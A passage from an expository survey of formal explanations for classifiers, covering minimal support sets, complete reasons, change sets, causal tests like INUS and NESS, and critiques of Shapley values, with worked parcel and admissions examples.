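One could choose the order for a good reason. If the shop trusts W's stock records more than V's, it can try removing V first, and the explanation will then mention W. This takes no extra computation. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes a similar procedure for image classifiers, which uses the model's own scores to set the order.

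The drawback is that someone has to justify the order. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) see a circularity in this, because one must already know which features matter to choose an order that leads to a short explanation, and the explanation was supposed to reveal that. A bad order can also lead to a needlessly long set. For the unpaid parcel with two empty warehouses, trying to remove P first leaves {W, V}, although {P} alone would do.

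One can also ask for a smallest support set. Ignatiev and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly tests the smallest candidate it has not yet ruled out and uses each counterexample to rule out more. For the paid parcel, the first candidate is the empty set. Suppose the solver returns an unpaid parcel that is otherwise unchanged. Only P differs, so every support set must contain P. The next candidate is {P}, and the solver might return a paid parcel for which both warehouses are empty. Every support set must then also contain W or V. The smallest sets that meet both conditions are {P, W} and {P, V}, and the algorithm will accept whichever it tries first.

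So the tie between the warehouses remains, and in the worst case the algorithm needs exponentially many calls to the solver. An explanation's size also depends on how the premises are listed. For the unpaid parcel with empty warehouses, {P} is smaller than {W, V}, but the two explanations would tie if the list had a single premise for stock at any warehouse.

The third option is to let the user choose among explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues allow users to state preferences, which makes sense for a clerk who can check one warehouse more easily than the other, but less so for a user with something to hide. Darwiche and Hirth describe a second admissions classifier that also accepts a rich hometown in place of high grades. Susan passed the exam, has high grades and comes from a rich hometown. A college that can choose between her two sufficient reasons could report the exam and the grades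 without revealing that the classifier also accepts a rich hometown.

Cooper and Amgoud propose a more principled way to choose between explanations. They compare the explanations' coverage, meaning the set of feasible cases to which each applies, and discard an explanation if another covers all the same cases and more. In the shop that offers gift wrap only after payment, {L, W} covers the gift-wrapped parcels with stock at W, while {P, W} covers every paid parcel with stock at W. They would therefore discard {L, W}, the explanation that mentions gift wrap, and this seems right. Coverage can't be used to choose between {P, W} and {P, V}, however, because each covers some parcels that the other doesn't. Cooper and Amgoud also show that constraints between premises make finding an explanation much harder computationally.

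### How hard the computation is

Testing whether a given set is a support set is co-NP-complete, provided the model runs quickly. The problem is in co-NP because every "no" has a short proof, a counterexample that anyone can check by running the model once. Nobody knows of a similarly short proof for every "yes". "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP.

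Finding one minimal set is in the class FP^NP, which means a program can do it with a polynomial number of calls to a solver for NP problems, whose "yes" answers have short proofs. The deletion algorithm needs only one call per premise, so finding a minimal set takes little computation beyond those calls.

Finding a smallest support set is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, which probably makes it much harder than finding a minimal one. A support set with at most five premises exists only if some set of five keeps the answer the same for every way of filling in the other premises. A solver for NP problems can check this for one candidate set at a time, but there can be exponentially many candidates. This is why Ignatiev and colleagues consider minimal sets more relevant in practice, even though they would prefer smallest ones.

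These results describe the worst case for classifiers in general. Marques-Silva stresses that modern solvers often handle very large problems that are hard in theory. In his 2022 survey, though, neural networks were one of the exceptions, because existing methods were too slow for them at large scale.

### Exact tests on neural networks

A neural network can have thousands of inputs, and researchers disagree about what the free ones should be allowed to do. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three versions of support:

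- Baseline: the free inputs all take fixed replacement values, such as a special "mask" token in a text.
- Probabilistic: the free inputs take random values, and the answer must stay the same with at least a chosen probability.
- Robust: the answer must stay the same for every value of the free inputs within some range around the actual case.

The baseline version is the easiest to test, since it takes one run of the network, but it can produce a support set that explains nothing. If the baseline for the parcel is "false" for every premise, the network already answers "no" in the baseline case, so the empty set supports every refusal.

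Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a smallest set is hard in all three versions for networks with ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. The problem is NP-complete for the baseline version, Σ₂ᴾ-complete for the robust version, and NP^PP-hard for the probabilistic version, where NP^PP is a class that combines a search for a set with the counting of outcomes. With n inputs, finding a robust set guaranteed to be within a factor of slightly less than √n of the smallest is still Σ₂ᴾ-hard (√n is 100 for 10,000 inputs).

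A minimal set is more manageable. Ignatiev and colleagues translate a ReLU network into linear constraints, with extra yes-or-no variables that record which units are switched on, so the solver can search for counterexamples as before. Later methods use the robust version, in which each free pixel can vary only slightly. This makes the search easier but weakens the conclusion, because a set that fixes the answer against faint noise may not fix it if someone paints over the rest of the image.

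Boumazouza and colleagues' method, FAME, makes the tests faster by replacing exact answers with safe estimates. It calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival class, and frees a whole batch of pixels when the sum of their limits is too small to change the answer. The sum matters because two pixels can each be unnecessary while the answer depends on having at least one of them, as with the two warehouses. The estimates can be too cautious, so FAME may keep a pixel that an exact test would free, but it never frees one wrongly.

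The table compares FAME with VeriX+, the leading exact method, on handwritten digits and traffic signs. It gives the average number of input features in the explanation and the average time to find it. The last column shows the results when VeriX+ is run after FAME to remove any unnecessary features that FAME kept.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
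| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, and its sets were smaller on three. The table also shows that the size of a minimal set can depend heavily on the search method. The first and last columns both report minimal sets for the same networks, but for the convolutional digit network the averages are 160 and 114 features. FAME doesn't need a preset order of removal, but it still uses a rule to choose which pixels to free first, and a different rule could lead to a different set. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, for which exact methods alone are currently impractical.

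### Explaining the last layer

Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, avoid most of the difficulty by looking for minimal sets of neurons near the output, where the arithmetic is simple. The last layer of most image classifiers gives each class a score by adding up weighted neuron outputs. If every output lies between 0 and 1, the smallest possible lead of the predicted class over a rival is

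> b + Σ (i in S) xᵢdᵢ + Σ (i not in S) min(0, dᵢ)

where xᵢ is the actual output of neuron i, dᵢ is how much more weight it has for the predicted class than for the rival, and b is a constant. S is a support set if this number is above zero for every rival, so each test needs only addition.

Suppose there is one rival and three neurons, each with an output of 1. The values of d are 3, 2 and 2, and b is −3. Any two neurons guarantee the answer, since even the weakest pair gives a lead of 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. No single neuron is enough, because the strongest gives only 3 − 3 = 0. Each of the three pairs is therefore a minimal set, and the order of removal determines which one is found.

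Hoarau and colleagues measured how the order of removal affects the size of minimal sets in a network that uses 512 neurons to classify pictures of cats, dogs and birds. When they removed neurons in their original numbering, the minimal sets had 434 members on average. Removing the neurons with the smallest total contribution first reduced this to 372. Another rule, which at each step removed the neuron that left the largest worst-case lead, reduced it to 354 but took 331 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 6 for the contribution rule.

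Even the best of these sets includes more than two thirds of the neurons, so a minimal set can still be large. The test also lets the free neurons take any combination of outputs, including combinations that no picture could produce, which may partly explain why the sets are so large. Hoarau and colleagues turn each set into a heatmap over the picture, but the guarantee covers the neurons, not the highlighted pixels. They also observe that several neurons can encode the same concept and call this redundancy harmless in practice. The redundancy doesn't affect the guarantee, but it means that a single minimal set leaves out neurons that could have replaced some of those it includes.

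### Sampling instead of proof

Researchers can also use sampling to estimate whether a set is sufficient. The best-known method is Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018. It holds some features at their actual values, varies the others at random and measures how often the answer stays the same, which is called the set's precision. Anchors adds features greedily until the precision passes a threshold the user chooses.

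If each free premise in the paid parcel example is equally likely to be true or false, {P} has a precision of 75 percent, because at least one warehouse has stock in three of the four possible combinations. It therefore passes a threshold of 70 percent, although payment doesn't guarantee the "yes". Darwiche and Hirth regard Anchors as approximating sufficient reasons, and call a result like this one, which leaves out part of a sufficient reason, "optimistic". A "pessimistic" result includes a whole sufficient reason and something extra.

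Sampling works with any model that someone can run, but the samples may be unrealistic. Bassan and colleagues point out that an input that combines part of a real case with random values may be unlike anything in the network's training data. The network's answer to such an input may be weak evidence of whether the set is sufficient.

Xing and Lagniez (2026) address this problem in *MiSS* for networks that recognise three-dimensional shapes from clouds of points. They divide each shape into 16 or 40 regions and replace the free regions with patches from real training shapes. A solver proposes sets of regions, and a statistical test samples each set until the samples show with enough confidence whether its precision is above or below the threshold. The solver rules out all subsets of a set that fails, and once a set passes, it looks only for smaller ones. If the search finishes, it returns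 a smallest set. If time runs out, it returns a set that passed the test but may not be the smallest.

This reasoning assumes that adding a region to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Xing and Lagniez state this assumption, but probabilistic support can violate it, as in the example of the unpaid parcel. The solver could then rule out a smaller set that would have passed the sufficiency test.

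On the ModelNet40 shape collection, their sets had an average precision of 87 percent for one network, against 59 percent for Anchors. The gap was smaller for a second network, at 90 percent against 83, and only about one percentage point on a second collection, ShapeNet. Stopping at the first set that passed gave almost the same precision as searching for a smallest one, and on ShapeNet it cut the running time from 36 to 4 for one of the networks. Searching for a smallest set therefore seems to have added little, at least by this measure.

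### Training a network to report its own set

In what they call sufficient subset training, Bassan and colleagues train the network to report a support set along with its answer, so no search is needed afterwards. The network has two outputs that share hidden layers. One is the usual prediction, and the other gives every input feature a number between 0 and 1. The features whose numbers reach a threshold form the reported set.

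During training, each example goes through the network twice. The first pass produces a prediction and a set. For the second pass, the features in the set keep their values and the others get new ones. These come from a fixed baseline, a random distribution or an adversarial attack, which searches for the values most likely to change the answer. The three options correspond to the baseline, probabilistic and robust versions of support. Training then minimises a sum of three losses:

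> L = L(prediction) + λ L(faithfulness) + ξ L(cardinality)

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The faithfulness term penalises the network when the second pass doesn't reproduce the first prediction, and the cardinality term adds up the numbers in the second output, which discourages large sets. Without the cardinality term, the network could include every feature in the set, since the full set is always sufficient. The weights λ and ξ determine how much sufficiency and brevity count relative to accuracy.

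Bassan and colleagues tested the method on image and language classification. They report that it found concise and faithful sets much more efficiently than methods that search after training, with comparable accuracy on the original task. But they compared explanations of specially trained networks with explanations of ordinary ones, so the shorter sets may partly reflect a change in what the networks depend on. That change could help someone building a new model, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing one.

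The training also doesn't guarantee that the set reported for a particular input fixes the answer, or that every feature in it is needed. A user who wants that guarantee still has to run an exact test and perhaps a deletion pass. The method doesn't settle which warehouse to name, either. A network trained on the parcel rule could learn to report W and leave out V, or the reverse, and the choice might depend only on its random starting weights.

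## The view that the whole family of support sets matters

A single minimal set for the paid parcel leaves out one of the warehouses, and the intersection of all the minimal sets leaves out both. On a third view, we therefore need the whole family of minimal support sets to account adequately for what the "yes" depends on.

### The complete reason

Darwiche and Hirth combine the family into one formula. The complete reason for a decision is the disjunction of all its minimal support sets, with every premise at its actual value. For the parcel with all four premises true, it is

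> (P ∧ W) ∨ (P ∧ V) = P ∧ (W ∨ V)

In words, the parcel ships because the customer has paid and at least one warehouse has the item. No single set of premises can express this, because a set can only combine premises with "and", not "or". The formula P is too weak to guarantee the "yes", and P ∧ W is too strong because it leaves out another combination that would have been enough.

Here the complete reason is the same as the model's rule, but in other cases it can be narrower. If only W has stock, the complete reason is P ∧ W, because the parcel doesn't satisfy the other alternative. Darwiche and Hirth prove that the prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the minimal support sets, so the formula contains the same information as the full list.

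### Five reasons for one admission

Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, describes a college admissions classifier with five features:

- E: the applicant passed the entrance exam.
- F: this is the applicant's first application.
- G: the applicant has high grades.
- J: the applicant has work experience.
- R: the applicant comes from a rich hometown.

R is a protected feature, meaning the college should not use it. Robin has all five features, and the classifier admits Robin. This decision has five minimal support sets: {E, F, G}, {E, F, J}, {E, G, R}, {E, J, R} and {G, J, R}. Three of these sets contain R.

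Darwiche first concludes that the decision on Robin is unbiased. A decision is biased if changing only protected features could change it. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every minimal support set contains a protected feature. {E, F, G} contains none, so it guarantees Robin's admission from any hometown.

The second conclusion is that the classifier is still biased, because it must make a biased decision about someone else. The set {E, G, R} guarantees admission but {E, G} does not, so the classifier rejects some applicant who passed the exam and has high grades. It would admit that applicant if they came from a rich hometown, so two applicants who differ only in hometown get different decisions. The decision about Scott, who differs from Robin only in having applied before, is biased. All four of his minimal sets contain R, and the classifier would reject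 him if he did not come from a rich hometown.

Robin's five sets have no member in common, so the trace is empty and doesn't mention the hometown. The trace of any other unbiased decision also omits protected features, because at least one of the decision's minimal sets has none and the trace contains only features found in every set. An auditor who saw only the traces of unbiased decisions would therefore never find the protected feature, whereas Robin's full family of sets is enough to prove that the classifier is biased.

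The trace works better in Scott's case, where it is {R}. The trace of a biased decision always contains the protected feature if there is only one, but if there are two, it can contain neither. Darwiche and Hirth describe another classifier, which requires high grades and at least one of three other things: passing the exam, being male, or coming from a rich hometown. Bob has high grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. His minimal sets are {grades, male} and {grades, hometown}, so the trace is {grades}. But the classifier would reject a woman from a poorer town with the same grades and exam result. Bob's case has the same structure as the paid parcel, with sex and hometown in place of the two warehouses.

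### Why relevance is hard to decide

Someone who wants to know whether the hometown could play any part in a decision needs to know whether it is relevant, meaning that it belongs to at least one minimal support set. A leave-one-out test can't settle this. Warehouse W, for example, is relevant, but removing it makes no difference while V still has the item.

Huang and colleagues prove that if a support set S contains a premise p, and S is no longer a support set when p is removed, then every minimal support set inside S contains p. So p is relevant exactly when such an S exists, and we can test for relevance by looking for one. For warehouse W, {P, W, L} is such a set, because it fixes the "yes" and {P, L} doesn't. This is in effect a leave-one-out test on W after V has been freed.

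Finding S is the hard part. Indispensability takes only one test per premise, but relevance may require searching every set that contains p, and with 20 premises there are 524,288 of them. A polynomial-time method exists for decision trees. The problem is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers and even harder, Σ₂ᴾ-hard, for classifiers in disjunctive normal form, which answer "yes" when a case meets any one of a list of conditions.

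### Too many sets to list

The main practical objection to this view is that there can be very many minimal sets. Suppose an order contains 20 different items, and the model answers "yes" if the customer has paid and each item is in stock at W or V. If both warehouses have everything, a minimal support set contains the payment premise and one of the two stock premises for each item. There are therefore 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal sets. Cooper and Amgoud's comparison of coverage wouldn't shorten the list, because each set covers some orders that the others don't.

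Darwiche's reply is that nobody has to write out the list. The complete reason for this order is short:

> P ∧ (W₁ ∨ V₁) ∧ (W₂ ∨ V₂) ∧ … ∧ (W₂₀ ∨ V₂₀)

Darwiche and Hirth represent the complete reason as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. If the classifier is already a suitable circuit, they can extract the complete reason in time proportional to the circuit's size, however many minimal sets there are. For the single parcel, the method works as follows:

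1. Write the rule as a series of tests: P ∧ (W ∨ (¬W ∧ V)), where ¬ means "not". This checks payment, then W, and then V only if W is empty.
2. At each test, add the condition under which both outcomes lead to "yes". If W has stock the answer is already "yes", and if it doesn't the answer is "yes" when V has stock, so the condition to add is V. The formula becomes P ∧ (W ∨ (¬W ∧ V) ∨ V).
3. Replace everything that is untrue of the actual parcel with "false". This removes ¬W ∧ V and leaves P ∧ (W ∨ V).

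Without the second step, the result would be P ∧ W, and V would disappear only because the circuit tests it last.

Once the circuit is built, it is quick to check whether a premise is indispensable or a decision is biased. Checking whether a premise is relevant can still be hard, and Huang and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even for free binary decision diagrams, a type of circuit that this method accepts. Turning a classifier into a circuit can also take a great deal of computation, and Darwiche identifies the development of better software for this step as the bottleneck. The step has worked for some small neural networks, including one he reports that tells the digits 0 and 1 apart in 16 × 16 images with 98.74 percent accuracy. For one image of a 0, a minimal support set contained only 3 of the 256 pixels.

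When no circuit is available, one can list only some of the minimal sets, as *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) suggests for ranking features. Every premise on a partial list is relevant, but a premise shared by all the sets found so far may be absent from one not yet found. If the search stops at {P, W}, for example, W will look indispensable even if another minimal set omits it.

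### Minimal change sets

We can also describe the family by what would change the answer. A change set is a group of premises that can change the answer if they vary while all the others keep their actual values, so the premises outside it are not a support set. The paid parcel has two minimal change sets, {P} and {W, V}. It doesn't ship if the customer hasn't paid or if both warehouses are empty.

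Every support set shares at least one premise with every change set. If a support set S and a change set Y had no premise in common, all of S would lie outside Y. By monotonicity, the premises outside Y would then form a support set, which contradicts the definition of a change set. Conversely, any set that shares a premise with every minimal change set is a support set. Otherwise, the premises outside it would form a change set, which would contain a minimal change set that shares no premise with it.

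The minimal support sets are therefore exactly the minimal sets that contain a member of every minimal change set, and the same is true with the two kinds swapped. For the parcel, a set that contains a member of both {P} and {W, V} needs P and one of the warehouses, which gives {P, W} and {P, V} again. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, credit this duality to a 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues and trace it to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrates it with a decision tree whose minimal support sets are {1, 4} and {3, 4} and whose minimal change sets are {4} and {1, 3}, the same pattern as the parcel.

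A premise is indispensable exactly when it forms a change set by itself, which is what the leave-one-out test checks. The trace therefore consists of the change sets of size one. Also listing the larger ones restores the information that the intersection drops. For the parcel, {W, V} shows that either warehouse can replace the other and that losing both would change the answer. Robin's trace is empty, but there are five minimal change sets: {E, G}, {E, J}, {E, R}, {F, R} and {G, J}. The set {F, R} shows how the hometown could matter, since the classifier would have rejected Robin if Robin had applied before and come from a poorer town.

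There can also be far fewer change sets than support sets. The order with 20 items has over a million minimal support sets but only 21 minimal change sets, one for payment and one for each item's pair of warehouses. But if the customer hasn't paid and nothing is in stock, the "no" has 21 minimal support sets and over a million minimal change sets.

### Causes that are not indispensable

Philosophers and lawyers developed similar ideas to deal with cases in which the but-for test identifies no cause. In 1965, the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that causes are typically INUS conditions, meaning insufficient but non-redundant parts of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Stock at W is an INUS condition. It is insufficient alone because the customer must also have paid. It is a non-redundant part of {P, W}, which is sufficient but unnecessary, since {P, V} is also sufficient. V and P are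 INUS conditions too, but gift wrap isn't.

Mackie also required that the cause of a particular event belong to every sufficient condition that was present. With both warehouses full, W fails because {P, V} is present, and V fails because {P, W} is. Only P passes, so his full test gives the intersection, even though being an INUS condition corresponds to relevance.

The legal scholar Richard Wright dropped that requirement. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. P, W and V all pass, since each is needed to make {P, W} or {P, V} sufficient. Each of the two fires that could have burned down the house on its own also passes. In the parcel example, this is the same condition that Huang and colleagues use to decide relevance. But Wright also considers how the outcome came about. If a clerk took the item from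 W, stock at V played no part in the shipment. A rule that gives only the answer for each combination of premises doesn't contain this information.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded version in 2004. A premise's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that premise. Payment has a degree of 1, because the "yes" already depends on it. W and V each have a degree of 1/2, because the other would have to be empty first. Gift wrap has a degree of 0. In this example, a relevant premise's degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest change set that contains it. For Robin, all five features, including the hometown, have a degree of 1/2.

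### Scores built from minimal sets

Other scores average over the minimal support sets. The Deegan–Packel index, which comes from the study of voting power, gives each minimal set equal weight and divides that weight equally among its members. For the paid parcel, P gets 1/2 and each warehouse gets 1/4. The Holler–Packel index counts the minimal sets that contain each premise, and the two indices can disagree. For the loan applicant with the minimal sets {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}, each feature appears in one set, so the Holler–Packel index scores all four equally. The Deegan–Packel index gives 1/3 each to the credit score and the bank balance, and 1/6 each to age and purpose. Biradar and colleagues propose using either index or a score based on responsibility.

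These scores are zero for irrelevant premises and positive for relevant ones. They can also show differences that the intersection does not. The hometown belongs to three of Robin's five minimal sets and the first application to only two, so the hometown, a protected feature, scores higher than the first application, which the college may legitimately use.

### The dispute over Shapley values

Shapley values are the best-known scores for explaining classifiers. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation, and the popular tool SHAP estimates them. To calculate them exactly for a true-or-false classifier, we count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and let every free premise be true or false with equal chance. We then fix the premises at their actual values one at a time and record how much each step changes the average answer. A premise's Shapley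 value is the average change from fixing it, taken over all possible orders.

For the paid parcel with everything true, the average is 3/8 before we fix anything. Fixing P raises it to 3/4, and then fixing W raises it to 1. Averaged over all orders, P gets 11/24, W and V get 1/12 each, and L gets 0. These values seem reasonable, but the unpaid parcel with full warehouses is more awkward. Its only minimal support set is {P}, so stock at W is irrelevant. W still gets 1/24 because fixing it while payment is free makes a "yes" more likely, as in the earlier example of probabilistic support.

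An irrelevant premise can even outrank a relevant one. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a family of models small enough to check by hand. One member has two true-or-false premises, A and B, and outputs a number. The output is 1 whenever A is true. When A is false, the output is 2 if B is true and −2 if B is false. In the actual case both premises are true, so the output is 1. A alone fixes this output, and B is irrelevant. The average output when neither premise is fixed is 1/2.

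| Order | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A moves the average from 1/2 to 1, a change of +1/2 | B leaves it at 1, a change of 0 |
| B, then A | B moves the average from 1/2 to 3/2, a change of +1 | A moves it from 3/2 to 1, a change of −1/2 |

A's two changes cancel out, so A gets 0 and B gets 1/2. B gets all the credit even though it can't affect the output as long as A stays true.

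In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang checked for such reversals in every non-constant yes-or-no classifier with four true-or-false features. In 62 percent of these rules, an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one in at least one case, and such cases made up about 10 percent of the total. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem is not limited to rules of a particular size. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found it in two published decision trees, for 151 of 768 inputs in a medical tree and 82 of 486 in one that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. These figures count every possible input equally, so the rates among real patients or fruit could be quite different.

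One reply is that a score's sign matters as well as its size. In one four-feature example, the irrelevant feature scores 0.17 and the three relevant ones score −0.12 each, so a reader could perhaps tell them apart. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that the irrelevant feature plays no part in producing the answer or in changing it. In 12 percent of the rules, they also found reversals in which both features had the same sign.

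A better reply is that Shapley values and minimal support sets measure different things. Shapley's axioms guarantee a score of zero only for a premise that never moves the average, whatever order the premises are added in, such as gift wrap. Stock at W makes a "yes" more likely in general, and its score of 1/24 reflects that. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that early advocates promised a score of zero for any feature with "no influence on the prediction", and that people naturally take this to be about the particular case. They also prove that irrelevant features never appear in a minimal adversarial example, a smallest set of changes that alters the classification. Their argument seems decisive against using Shapley values to find out what fixes a particular answer, but it is much weaker against using them to describe how the average answer moves, which is what they measure by definition.

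The critics have also changed their position. In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. By 2025 Marques-Silva and colleagues blamed only the quantity that the values divide up, the average answer, and proposed replacing it. One replacement follows the index of voting power that Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954. It gives a set of premises the value 1 if it is a support set and 0 otherwise, so the credit in each order goes to the premise that completes a support set. An irrelevant premise never completes one, and a relevant premise does in at least one order, so the reversals disappear.

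The corrected scores can be hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva argued in their paper on inadequacy that, for a common class of circuits, no score that is zero for all irrelevant features and no others can be computed in polynomial time unless P = NP, because computing it would solve the NP-complete problem of deciding relevance. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore estimate their corrected scores, which can introduce new errors. In Huang and Marques-Silva's tests on six datasets, SHAP's ranking fully matched the exact Shapley ranking in only 113 of 3,200 cases.

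For the paid parcel with everything true, all of these scores put the premises in the same order, although the numbers differ:

| Score | P | W | V | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deegan–Packel index | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the average answer | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Shapley value using support sets | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

None of the scores preserves the whole family, because a list of numbers doesn't show which premises work together. Suppose one model answers "yes" when a and b are both true or c and d are both true, and another answers "yes" when a and c are both true or b and d are both true. If all four premises are true, every score in the table gives them equal credit in both models. But if a turns out to be false, the first model's "yes" depends on c and d, while the second model's depends on b and d.

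## When an answer has more than one minimal support set

The choice between reporting one minimal support set, all of them, or only the premises they share matters only when an answer has more than one such set. With global support, this can happen only if some combinations of premise values are impossible.

### Why the global set is unique

Bassan and colleagues (2024) derive uniqueness from a simpler fact. If every combination of values is feasible, the premises that two global support sets share also form a global support set. To prove this, let S and T be global support sets, and let y and z be any two assignments that agree on every premise that S and T share. We need to show that y and z get the same answer. Let w be the assignment that takes its values for the premises in S from y and all its other values from z.

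- On S, w agrees with y by construction. S is a support set, so f(w) = f(y).
- On T, w agrees with z. The premises of T outside S take their values from z, and y and z agree on the rest. T is a support set, so f(w) = f(z).

So f(y) = f(z), and the overlap of S and T is a global support set. If S and T are both minimal, neither contains a smaller support set, so their overlap must equal both S and T. S and T are therefore the same set.

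The proof uses feasibility only to ensure that the assignment w, which mixes values from two different cases, can occur. The proof needs this because the definition of support doesn't cover impossible assignments.

Uniqueness also makes some computations easier, because the only minimal set must also be the smallest. Bassan and colleagues show that finding the smallest global set takes polynomial time for decision trees, whereas the local version of the problem is NP-complete. For neural networks, the global version is coNP-complete and the local one is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. But for linear classifiers, the local problem is easy and the global one is coNP-complete. In their 2026 paper, however, Bassan and colleagues note that a strict global set often includes nearly every input, which makes it less informative.

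### What follows for the trace

The proof also covers Abdaljalil and colleagues' global definition if we replace the answer f with the answer probabilities K. They remark that minimal support sets need not be unique. The proof implies that there can be more than one only if some combinations are impossible, a conclusion they don't draw themselves.

Their paper leaves open whether such combinations count. It defines support over the "joint configuration space" of the premises, which could mean every combination of the individual values or only the combinations that can occur together. One of its bounds on computing time multiplies the number of values each premise can take, which fits the wider reading, but the remark about uniqueness makes sense only on the narrower one.

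The narrower reading suits the lists that their method produces, because the first prompt asks for facts and subgoals together. They illustrate the method with a problem in which the model works out a speed and deduces that a 180-mile trip takes 4.5 hours. Suppose the model's list for a problem like this has four entries:

- The first trip was 120 miles long.
- The first trip took 3 hours.
- The speed is 40 miles per hour.
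- The second trip is 180 miles long.

The first two entries determine the third, the speed, so many combinations of values are impossible. If the model's answers follow the arithmetic, there are two minimal global support sets. One contains the speed and the second distance, and the other contains every entry except the speed. Only the second distance is in both, so the trace contains nothing else. A model asked for subgoals may well list the speed even though it is redundant.

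### Alternative routes to the same answer

An answer can have several local support sets even when every combination is possible. For the paid parcel with everything true, {P, W} and {P, V} are both local support sets, but their overlap, {P}, is not. We can see where the proof fails by taking y to be the actual parcel and z to be a paid parcel for which both warehouses are empty, so that y and z agree on P. The mixed assignment w then has payment, stock at W and no stock at V. It agrees with y on {P, W}, so it gets a "yes", as the first step requires.

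The second step would use {P, V} to show that w and z get the same answer. They have the same values for P and V, but V is "empty" in both and "in stock" in the actual parcel. A local support set guarantees the answer only for parcels that match the actual one on its premises, so the step fails, and z in fact gets a "no".

This kind of non-uniqueness arises because the rule itself can be satisfied in more than one way. Bassan and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that the number of minimal local sets for n inputs can grow in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n. A threshold rule is enough to produce this growth. Suppose a large order ships whenever at least five of ten warehouses have stock, and all ten do. Any five warehouses form a minimal local support set, so there are 252 such sets. The only minimal global set contains all ten warehouses, because each one decides the answer when exactly four of the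 others have stock.

### Premises that depend on each other

Dependence among premises can affect both kinds of support. Suppose that warehouses W and V no longer keep separate records, and both stock premises copy a single record. They are now always both true or both false. The rule is unchanged, but the minimal sets differ:

| Case | Separate records | One shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, both in stock | {P, W}, {P, V} | {P, W}, {P, V} |
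| Paid, both empty | {W, V} | {W}, {V} |
| Unpaid, both in stock | {P} | {P} |
| Unpaid, both empty | {P}, {W, V} | {P}, {W}, {V} |
| Global | {P, W, V} | {P, W}, {P, V} |

The global set is no longer unique. The proof would again need a parcel with stock at W and none at V, which cannot occur. The trace in the second row also changes. With separate records, a paid parcel with empty warehouses has the trace {W, V}, which explains well why it can't ship, but with a shared record the trace is empty because either premise can replace the other.

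The top row stays the same whether W and V have separate records or share one. With separate records, V could supply the item if W ran out. When the record is shared, both columns hold the same fact, so a single error in the record would affect both. The rules P ∧ W, P ∧ V and P ∧ (W ∨ V) also then give the same answer in every feasible case, so no test on feasible parcels can show which column the model reads.

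Not every constraint has this effect on global support. In the shop that offers gift wrap only after payment, the parcel with everything true has four minimal local sets instead of two, because L can now replace P. But {P, W, V} is still the only minimal global set. Parcels without gift wrap can be either paid or unpaid, so payment can still change the answer by itself.

### Explanations that exist only because of a constraint

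Cooper and Amgoud show how constraints can produce misleading local explanations. In their simplest example, a classifier has two true-or-false features, a and b. It answers "yes" when a is false, regardless of b. Suppose that a cannot be true while b is false. When both are false, {a} is a minimal support set, and so is {b}, because a must be false whenever b is. Cooper and Amgoud call {b} a superfluous explanation. Without the constraint, {a} would be the only minimal set. The constraint adds {b}, which has no member in common with {a}, so the trace is empty even though the classifier uses only one feature.

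Another of their classifiers answers "yes" if a person is a woman or is pregnant, with the constraint that only women can be pregnant. A pregnant woman's "yes" has the minimal sets {woman} and {pregnant}. Cooper and Amgoud consider {pregnant} redundant, because what holds for women in general also holds for pregnant women. That seems right as a description of who gets a "yes", but an auditor checking whether a program uses sensitive information might want to know that the rule mentions pregnancy.

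The number of such explanations can grow very quickly. In a further example, a classifier with n true-or-false features reads only the last one. A constraint makes that feature true exactly when at least half of n, rounded down, of the other features are true. Take n = 10 and a case in which all ten features are true. The tenth feature alone fixes the answer. Any five of the other nine also fix it, because they force the tenth to be true, and no four of them do. There are 126 ways to choose five features from nine, so the answer has 127 minimal sets. (Cooper and Amgoud print a formula that gives 252 for the sets of five, but it counts choices from all ten features, whereas their own description uses only the other nine.)

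The intersection of the 127 sets is empty. Global support has two minimal sets, one containing only the tenth feature and the other containing the remaining nine, and their intersection is also empty.

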